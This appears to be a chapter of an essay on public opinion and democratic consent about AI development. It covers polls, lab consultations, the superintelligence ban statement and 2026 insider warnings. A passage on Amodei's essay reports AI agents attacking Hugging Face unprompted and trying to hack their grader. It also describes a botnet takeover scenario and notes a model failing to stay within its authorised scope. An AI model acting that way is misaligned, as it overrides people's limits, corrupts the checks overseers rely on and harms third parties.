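Political loyalties may matter more than predictions of when AI will arrive. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in Public Opinion Quarterly, which found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America. But the experiment also gave people little reason to reconsider policy. Menon and Zhang's texts described a danger and when it might arrive, but didn't cover the alternative policies that Dahl wanted citizens to be able to learn about, so participants learned nothing about whether retraining works or what a basic income would cost.

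### Whether one text was too weak

A single text might be too little to change anyone's mind. The best evidence on this comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would be similar across topics.

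The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P value estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, with a correction for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
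| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
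| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A few headlines were enough to change what people thought AI could do, so brevity alone doesn't explain Menon and Zhang's result. People's views on extinction, which most have probably thought about very little, may be easier to change than their views on their own jobs, which they know well. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and it was weaker on the ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in the May experiment but don't report the result in the main text of their article.

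The researchers focused on the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They found no consistent evidence of this. The one sign of distraction, in May, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. In February, headlines about extinction even made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. These results weaken one reason for insiders to keep quiet in public, though legislators might still get distracted.

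A longer encounter seems to have changed people's views more. At a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation about AI risk, the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk if AI development went unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also found that people who already knew the subject shifted less. But people who attend an event on AI risk are not typical, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests, and answers given straight after a persuasive talk may not last. Reading has also had less effect on experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found only a minor trend towards more concern among AI experts who were given articles on AI safety, and it was too weak to be sure it was real.

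None of these experiments can show what effect months of news or argument would have. Menon and Zhang surveyed each person once, so they could not follow changes over time. The political scientist Beatrice Magistro has a Russell Sage Foundation grant for a study that might detect slower changes. *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* involves four waves of a YouGov survey over 18 months, with 2,000 people in each wave.

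Menon and Zhang's data also predate the 2026 warnings and shift in opinion, so the same text might have a different effect now. Their questions were about jobs, and someone who doesn't want a basic income might still want a legislature to decide whether labs may automate AI research.

### The deficit model

The deficit model predicts that people will come to agree with the experts once they have the information. Menon and Zhang's experiment wasn't a fair test of that prediction, though its result seems to count against it. Each participant received one of three dates, at most one of which could be right. Anyone who accepted whichever date they received would have been easily led rather than well informed. If a single text had changed people's views on policy, that should have alarmed anyone worried about labs spreading hype.

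A University College London (UCL) survey in summer 2024 found that AI researchers nevertheless tend to hold the deficit model. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also reports that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which roughly means once the technology reaches users rather than while researchers are deciding what to build. Researchers who think the public's objections are mistakes have little reason to ask for its views early.

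The team later criticised this way of thinking in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), which says that scientists and policymakers have often blamed mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. The team's own results give some reason to doubt that ignorance explains the public's fears about AI, since researchers would then be expected to have different ones. When the team compared 4,260 researchers with the British public, both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

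The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Among researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. A defender of the deficit model could argue that researchers know about uses of AI that the public has never heard of. But the difference may reflect researchers' interests as much as their knowledge, because they get more from AI than most people do, including their salaries.

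These comparisons are rough. The researchers came from 92 countries, while the public surveys were British and conducted a year earlier. Only about 5% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, and 77% of those in the final sample worked at universities or research organisations. The results are therefore weak evidence about frontier labs, although researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

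The researchers also disagree about what the public fails to understand. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked the researchers what one thing worried them most, about 5% named the public's understanding of AI and another 5% named hype. One worried that people can't recognise that current AI "is not intelligent". Shumer complained instead that people underestimate AI because they judge it by old free versions. Experts disagree about AI's future, and until they agree on what information the public lacks, no one can supply it.

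Politicians use the deficit model too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) quoted Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". Kyle wanted to win the public over by inspiring confidence. This approach treats the direction of AI as settled and tries to change only how the public feels about it.

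The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, reached a different conclusion after surveying 3,513 UK adults with the Alan Turing Institute. Roshni Modhvadia, one of its researchers, told Communications of the ACM that people understand what AI might mean for society and have "nuanced views" that don't depend on technical knowledge. For instance, Black and Asian respondents were more concerned about facial recognition in policing, which, she pointed out, disproportionately affects minority ethnic communities.

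ITI (2025), the British institute for translators and interpreters, reports that 65% of respondents would feel more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions, and 61% wanted information about how AI makes decisions about them. These are demands for accountability, and teaching people how neural networks work would not meet them.

Even if we reject the deficit model, people may still know too little. Only 18% of the same UK sample knew that AI could help determine who is eligible for welfare benefits. A claimant with sensible views about such a system can't object to it if she doesn't know it exists.

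### What citizens are owed

Menon and Zhang's result gives little support to Clark's hope that an informed public would put pressure on the labs. But even if informing people doesn't change what they want, labs still have a reason to do it under Dahl's condition of enlightened understanding, which doesn't depend on whether anyone changes their mind. Similarly, a surgeon has to explain an operation's risks even if nearly every patient will agree to it, because the patient has to live with the result.

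To act together, people also need some idea of what is coming. *The Future as a Democratic Resource* (2025) argues that visions of the future help citizens see the present critically and form a collective agent. A worker can prepare for job losses alone, but she can't campaign for a law against something nobody has heard about.

Informing citizens can also give their existing views more authority. While people know little about the insiders' case, labs can dismiss their opposition as ignorance, and critics can dismiss their acquiescence in the same way. Both would be harder if citizens had heard the case, the objections to it and the policies on offer, and had kept their views. If those citizens still wanted no new restrictions, labs could fairly cite that in their defence. Labs can't cite Menon and Zhang's participants, who read at most one text about jobs and gave no opinion on what labs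 should be allowed to build.

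## Two ways of seeking public consent: lab consultations and a "public buy-in" condition

AI labs and their critics have both asked the public more directly what it wants from AI developers. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic held consultations on how their models should behave. In October 2025 a campaign group called for a ban on superintelligence until there is public support for it, and published a poll in which most Americans did not support building it. The labs asked a narrower question than the campaigners, but they could act on the answers.

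### How OpenAI consulted people

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) described a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and decides on an outcome in a transparent way. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and report by 20 October. OpenAI suggested questions such as when an assistant should give medical or legal advice, whether it should offer emotional support, and whom it should depict when a user asks for a picture of "a CEO".

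Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the different ways the ten winning teams combined people's answers. One team's chatbot turned people's reactions to scenarios into "value cards" for them to review. Another team gave people voting tokens to spread across many statements to show how strongly they felt. The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies with support across political divides. Every guideline that its US participants produced, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. But in each session a few people thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting overruled them.

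OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In January 2024 it set up a team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions that it later ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the first study in which public input led to changes in the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. Where the two rankings differed most, a researcher or another AI model proposed a change to bring the Spec closer to the participants' views. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some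 of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

Participants and the AI model agreed about 80% of the time, which OpenAI took as a sign that people largely support its rules. The figure may overstate that support, because the ranking model had previously trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI thinks this probably influenced how the model read the Spec, so some of the agreement could come from the model's knowledge of what people like. OpenAI also acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with the participants, and that a process with so many automated steps may not offer enough legitimacy.

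In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released about 15,000 criteria for good answers that participants in the same study had written or rated. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec and that staff from a range of departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

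### How Anthropic consulted people

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public participation in technology, to find out what a constitution written by the public would look like. They asked about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform. Polis groups people by how they vote, so organisers can look for rules that different groups accept.

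Anthropic turned the results into a constitution and trained a new model on it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that some of the public's rules matched the company's own and others did not. In the research paper of the same name, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found that the model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well. This is evidence against the fear that public input would make a technical product worse. Anthropic still decides Claude's values itself.

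### What the labs didn't ask

Neither consultation asked whether the company should build more capable models, or how fast. OpenAI said it kept to model behaviour because it could change a model as people recommended and compare the versions. It recognised that a democratic process might one day cover other matters, such as AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits, but it didn't mention whether to go ahead with more capable models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* also started from the spread of generative AI, and argued that because AI will shape how people work and communicate, the public should have input into how it behaves.

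So participants had a voice but no control over the agenda, much like the ordinary members in Dahl's story of the executive committee. Huang and colleagues say there is a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how a model behaves. But the labs alone have made the earlier and more important decision to build it.

In the labs' defence, it is hard to see how a company could usefully ask 1,000 people whether it should exist, because if they said no, its competitors would carry on. How a chatbot behaves also matters a good deal to its users. OpenAI described its grants as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute, and warned applicants about "participation washing", in which an organisation uses a consultation to look more democratic than it is. The consultations become misleading only if someone cites them as consent to the whole enterprise.

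In September 2026, OpenAI called for democratic choices about rapid AI self-improvement. It had three years' experience consulting the public by then, but it didn't propose to consult anyone about those choices.

### A ban until the public agrees

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised their Statement on Superintelligence. The statement makes lifting the ban conditional on broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and on "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's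 former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, calling it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition but leaves out the second, public buy-in. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe and most people still didn't want it, the ban would stay. The statement would let the public refuse the technology itself, which neither lab's consultation did.

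The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the statement counterproductive. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, recounts Ball's exchange with Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Ball argued that any version precise enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign", because only a powerful global body could stop everyone from building superintelligence. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He is right about that, but a demand can be reasonable before anyone knows how to meet it.

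One reader of the exchange asked whether any technology had ever met the statement's two conditions. Probably none has, but few technologies have threatened to wipe out humanity, as Vox pointed out in 2023. The most useful precedent Vox gave is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which states agreed not to station nuclear weapons in space before any had done so. Governments negotiated and ratified that treaty, so whatever public support it had came through them.

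In the same exchange, Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, remembered hearing at OpenAI that "We need to sell the public on AGI, otherwise they'll be angry". This suggests a risk in the buy-in condition. If buy-in became a legal requirement, it would give labs a strong reason to promote AGI and their opponents an equally strong reason to frighten people, and the dispute over hype would then determine whether anyone could build the technology.

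### What the polls found

Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults that Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents were asked how, if at all, developers should proceed with superhuman AI, described as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The headline figure of 64% combines the 30% who said that superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34% who said that it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

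The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, had found something similar two years earlier. It has since polled voters on an off switch for the most powerful systems (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The newest result comes from another Bryson Gillette survey, which Mousicos covered a few days before the US elections (*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

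| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence | 63% agreed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How, if at all, to develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% wanted one |
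| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |

The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the difference between 64% and 58% doesn't show that opposition fell. In the 2026 survey, 61% also thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

Four surveys with majorities on the same side are good evidence that Americans have not endorsed the race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) goes further and interprets its results as "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously.

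### Whether a poll can give consent

The 34% share who would wait for confirmation of safety weakens that claim. Many people at frontier labs could choose the same answer, because the labs also say they want to build superintelligence safely. The disagreement is over who confirms the safety and how strictly, which the poll's 64% figure doesn't settle.

Tegmark stretched the results further when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. But the full results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) show that 16% were "bought in", a category that also includes people who would leave development to normal business processes. Tegmark's 95% therefore included about 11% of respondents who accepted something close to what companies say they are doing. A further 16%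 were ambiguous.

People's answers may also be shallow. Respondents rated several approaches to AI separately. 64% supported an immediate pause and even more supported regulating AI "like software", so at least 28% must have supported both. Someone could want a pause first and ordinary software rules later, but it seems likelier that many people approved of anything that sounded like supervision. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that views on chatbots could change from day to day. Views on superintelligence, which most people have thought about much less, may be no steadier.

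Bryson Gillette found that 72% of people who scored high on a test of what AI can do were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers, which suggests that ignorance doesn't explain the opposition. However, the test gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so people who had followed the warnings about AI would have done well on it. People who worked in AI had a different kind of knowledge, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

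Wording probably had an effect too. The survey question was fairly even, with critics warning of "extreme risks" and proponents promising "enormous benefits", but it left out what respondents would give up under a ban. The AI Policy Institute did better here in its 2023 poll by asking in five different ways whether the US should hold back even if China might get ahead. A majority rejected the China argument each time. In one version, 67% wanted limits on how powerful models could become, and 14% disagreed.

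The sponsors of these polls want regulation, and they choose the questions and which results to headline. But not every bias helps them. Bryson Gillette's respondents answered online, and some of OpenAI's teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others.

A respondent who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist gives up nothing by supporting a ban on it. Such respondents were probably a minority in the 2025 poll, where 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI and 49% expected it within five years. The public gave a much slower timetable in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But the 2025 poll may have created some of the expectation it measured, because it had told respondents that companies intended to build such systems and that many researchers thought they could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

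### Choices in seven countries

These polls are all American, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared the preferences of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the US. They used a conjoint experiment, which makes people choose between whole policies instead of approving or rejecting one idea at a time. This shows whether people would give up safety or innovation, since they can approve of both when asked about each separately.

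In December 2025, each participant compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The researchers randomly varied three features of each proposal: whether it aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. A participant might have to choose between a national safety rule written by firms and an international innovation rule written by governments, and that choice alone wouldn't show which feature mattered to her. Over thousands of choices, though, safety proposals appear with every combination of the other features, so the difference between how often safety and innovation proposals win shows the effect of safety itself.

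Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. A rough calculation that excludes those pairs suggests that people chose safety about 60% of the time. They preferred governments to firms, and international to national rules, only about 53% of the time.

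The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the US and more modest in India. In China it was too weak to rule out chance. Brazilians had a slight preference for letting firms write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, with its emphasis on innovation and the market, is the worst fit for public preferences, including those of Americans.

This experiment is better evidence than the advocacy polls that people care about safety when it competes with something else they want. It also shows a milder preference for safety than the polls do, although the comparison is loose because the experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare rather than whether to build superintelligence. One result is awkward for the Statement on Superintelligence, because a ban would have to bind both China and the US, the two countries where people did not favour international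 rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

### What would count as buy-in

The statement doesn't say how to measure buy-in or how much would be "strong". If a government used the 2025 poll, the condition would clearly fail, since only 16% of Americans had bought in to superhuman AI. But if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% who were waiting for confirmation might also buy in, bringing the total to 50%. Adding everyone in the ambiguous group would bring it to 66%. Whether the ban ended could then depend on whether "strong" meant half of the public or two-thirds.

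People also haven't agreed in advance to be bound by a poll. Respondents don't know that they are authorising anything, and people have nobody to hold responsible if the decision turns out badly. Polls can't replace a decision, but they can help a legislature learn what voters think, and they can show that a claim of public support is false.

A referendum would be binding, and the campaign would give people time to learn about the issue. But the vote would reduce the issue to one yes-or-no question about a technology whose definition varies between surveys. Wealthy labs could fund much of the campaign, and the result would apply in only one country.

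A vote in a legislature comes closest to a public mandate in the ordinary sense. Legislators can define superintelligence, call witnesses, see confidential evidence and change the law if they were wrong, and voters can remove them. The difficulty in the US is low trust in government. Rose notes that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to regulate AI, while confidence in the federal government has collapsed. In the 2025 poll, people's first choice to decide on advanced AI was international scientific organisations, with national agencies close behind. A legislature could ask such bodies to judge safety while keeping the final decision for itself.

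### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is designed to find out what people would think about a subject if they had considered it, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think when they have hardly done so. The organisers first survey a representative sample. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the same questionnaire again. A control group answers the questions without the discussion, which helps to show whether the deliberation or something in the news changed people's minds.

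This answers several objections to ordinary polls. Participants have time to form a view, they can ask what a vaguely worded proposal means, and those who doubt that superintelligence is possible can hear why others expect it. If people from both sides check the briefing, the sponsor has less influence over the result. The process comes close to what Dahl meant by enlightened understanding, at least for the few hundred people who take part. The rest of the public is no better informed, and the organisers still choose the topic.

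The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held two deliberative polls on AI in the autumn of 2025. The first, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, dealt with a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. It had 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado. Because the groups were small, the margin of error is about 9 points for a difference between the national participants and their control group of 273, and about 18 points for Colorado. Rose notes that Colorado has since repealed and replaced its AI law.

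The second came closer to the labs' work. In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became open to these if, for example, the user had to approve each action before it was final. The industry partners included Meta and Microsoft. Outside groups, among them the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance. The forum covered how companies should build and deploy agents, but not whether they should build much more powerful ones. Stanford has announced another forum for 2026 with more companies, again on agents.

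Nobody seems to have held a deliberative poll in 2025 or 2026 on whether, or how fast, to build AGI or superintelligence. The method is available, and AI assistance could in principle extend it to many more people. Stanford already uses an AI-assisted platform for its discussions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. That would matter particularly here, because a discussion of whether to stop AI companies could run on those companies' own software.

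If a lab or the Future of Life Institute paid for such a poll, the other side would have reason to distrust it. A legislature could commission one instead, let both sides check the briefing, and promise to debate the result within a fixed time. That promise would link participants' answers to a body with the authority to act on them, which neither the labs' consultations nor the campaigners' polls did.

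## The insiders' warnings of 2026 and the public's reaction

In the second half of 2026, insiders' expectations about AI became front-page news in the United States. By late September, about seven in ten Americans said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and more than half thought a slowdown would be good. Nine days after the polling ended, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety that did not limit the speed of AI development.

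### What the insiders asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warned of a real risk that AI's capabilities would grow faster than people could understand or control them, and said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and the signatories left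 open when anyone should use the tools.

The letter adds a little to what is known about the labs' ordinary staff. More than a thousand of them were worried enough about runaway acceleration to sign, and the total passed 1,200 within days. But the signatories chose themselves. They also gave no dates and admitted that it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. The letter was not a revolt against management either, since Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

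In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic because he feared that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, echoed him and put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. The technology writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, treats Coxon's post and resignation as the moment when concern about AI safety went mainstream. A citizen can learn from these warnings how worried two well-placed people are, but not what to ask of her government. Hubinger's figure is also his own judgement, which outsiders can't check.

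The fullest proposal came a few days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer without being asked, and had tried to hack into the program that was grading their work. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

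Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

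Amodei called the second step "Democratic Coordination", but "democratic" refers to the countries where the labs are based. Voters' only role is to elect governments that might help, for instance by exempting the labs from competition law, which can stop rivals from agreeing to hold back development. He did write that society "must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. More time would help meet Dahl's condition of enlightened understanding, because people can hardly learn about a decision in a reasonable time if its subject changes every few months. But a say in how AI is used does not include a say in whether labs should build the next version, and none of the three steps includes public deliberation.

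Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to the industry policing itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning the race. This objection holds even if Amodei's warnings are sincere and not marketing. Amodei's partial answer, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, was that laws take time and AI moves quickly, so companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work. He is right that legislatures are slow, but the same reasoning would leave every urgent decision about AI to the labs, and by their account most of the important decisions are urgent.

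At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. OpenAI asked nothing of the government or the public. Few people will complain that it was too careful, but it could also have released the model, and citizens would have had no more influence over that decision.

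In November the warning came from Meta, whose chief executive had been cooler towards a slowdown. "Superintelligence is arriving", wrote Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, in a post that Common Dreams reported. He thought people's actions over the next year would matter greatly, and he urged the industry to put safety first and stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, noted that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor suggested that the government should make it. Fithian wanted labs to stop training new frontier models at once while society deliberated, and he wanted "democratic government, not Big Tech, to set the agenda". This is Dahl's condition of agenda control in almost the same words. Wang's statement is still useful to his critics, because Meta can't easily treat the building of superintelligence as settled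 when an executive in charge of building it has said it isn't inevitable.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters asked about the warnings within days of Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos results, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey with YouGov from the same week. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a larger October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

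| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | What people judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Whether they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown | 69% had |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Slowing down AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Whether safe development or staying ahead of the world matters more | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
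| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
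| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Federal regulation of AI | About two-thirds said not enough, 22% about right |

ABC put some of its questions to only half of the sample. Two other polls that autumn had similar results. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI's leaders.

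Most of the apparent change between the September and October polls in the table probably comes from how easy each pollster made it to have no opinion. Half of the respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, while almost everyone in the October ABC poll chose a side. Hostility to AI rose from 39% to 57%, which could suggest growing alarm, but enthusiasm also rose, from 11% to 42%.

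Change can be measured only on the two questions that were asked more than once. Reuters/Ipsos had asked about AI's impact on society in August, when 36% called it negative. The September figure was three points higher and the highest since the series began in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so the margin for the difference between them is about four, and the rise may be chance. August was also a poor baseline for measuring the warnings' effect, because the July letter had already appeared.

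ABC asked in both April and October which party people trust to handle AI. The two parties were roughly tied in April, and by October Democrats led 26% to 19%. About half of Americans trusted neither party in both polls. People may have become somewhat more willing to blame the party in power without becoming more confident that someone else would do better.

The CBS and ABC polls also can't show whether views on AI became more partisan, because they asked different questions. CBS reported in September that views on AI didn't closely follow party or age. In ABC's October poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans. Trump and the six executives signed their voluntary agreement in between, which could have led voters to take sides, but the divide may also have existed all along.

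### Worry without dates

The legitimacy argument starts from a difference in expectations, but none of the questions in the table covered when people expect anything to happen. A respondent who fears extinction in 2030 and one who fears it in 2090 could both call the risk high, as could two people who disagree about how likely it is. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% might call the risk high because a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is appalling, or might not because extinction would still be unlikely.

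ABC's other results suggest that some people were expressing a general opinion of AI. Only 34% saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of human extinction. Yet AI already makes tasks easier for many people, and half of the sample said it was good for them personally. It seems unlikely that respondents judged the two outcomes separately and found them about equally likely, and many may have answered negatively because they dislike AI.

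People also seem to have answered with recent events in mind. The danger most often rated high was AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), which OpenAI's agents had done that summer, followed by the elimination of many jobs (65%). People who give these answers expect a good deal from AI. But they may be reporting what they have read about the present, and could still expect progress to slow soon, as the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did. That panel repeats its questions, so it could show whether the warnings changed anyone's forecast dates, but its eighth wave ended in May, before the letter.

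The polls also do not contradict Menon and Zhang's experiment, which found that forecasts could raise concern without changing the policies people wanted. A majority favoured slowing down in September 2026, but no poll had asked the same question before the warnings, so nobody can tell how many of those people had been persuaded. Some of the support may also come from how the question was framed. Respondents who are told that AI companies themselves want a slowdown have little reason to defend the companies' freedom to move quickly.

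### Slower, but ahead of China

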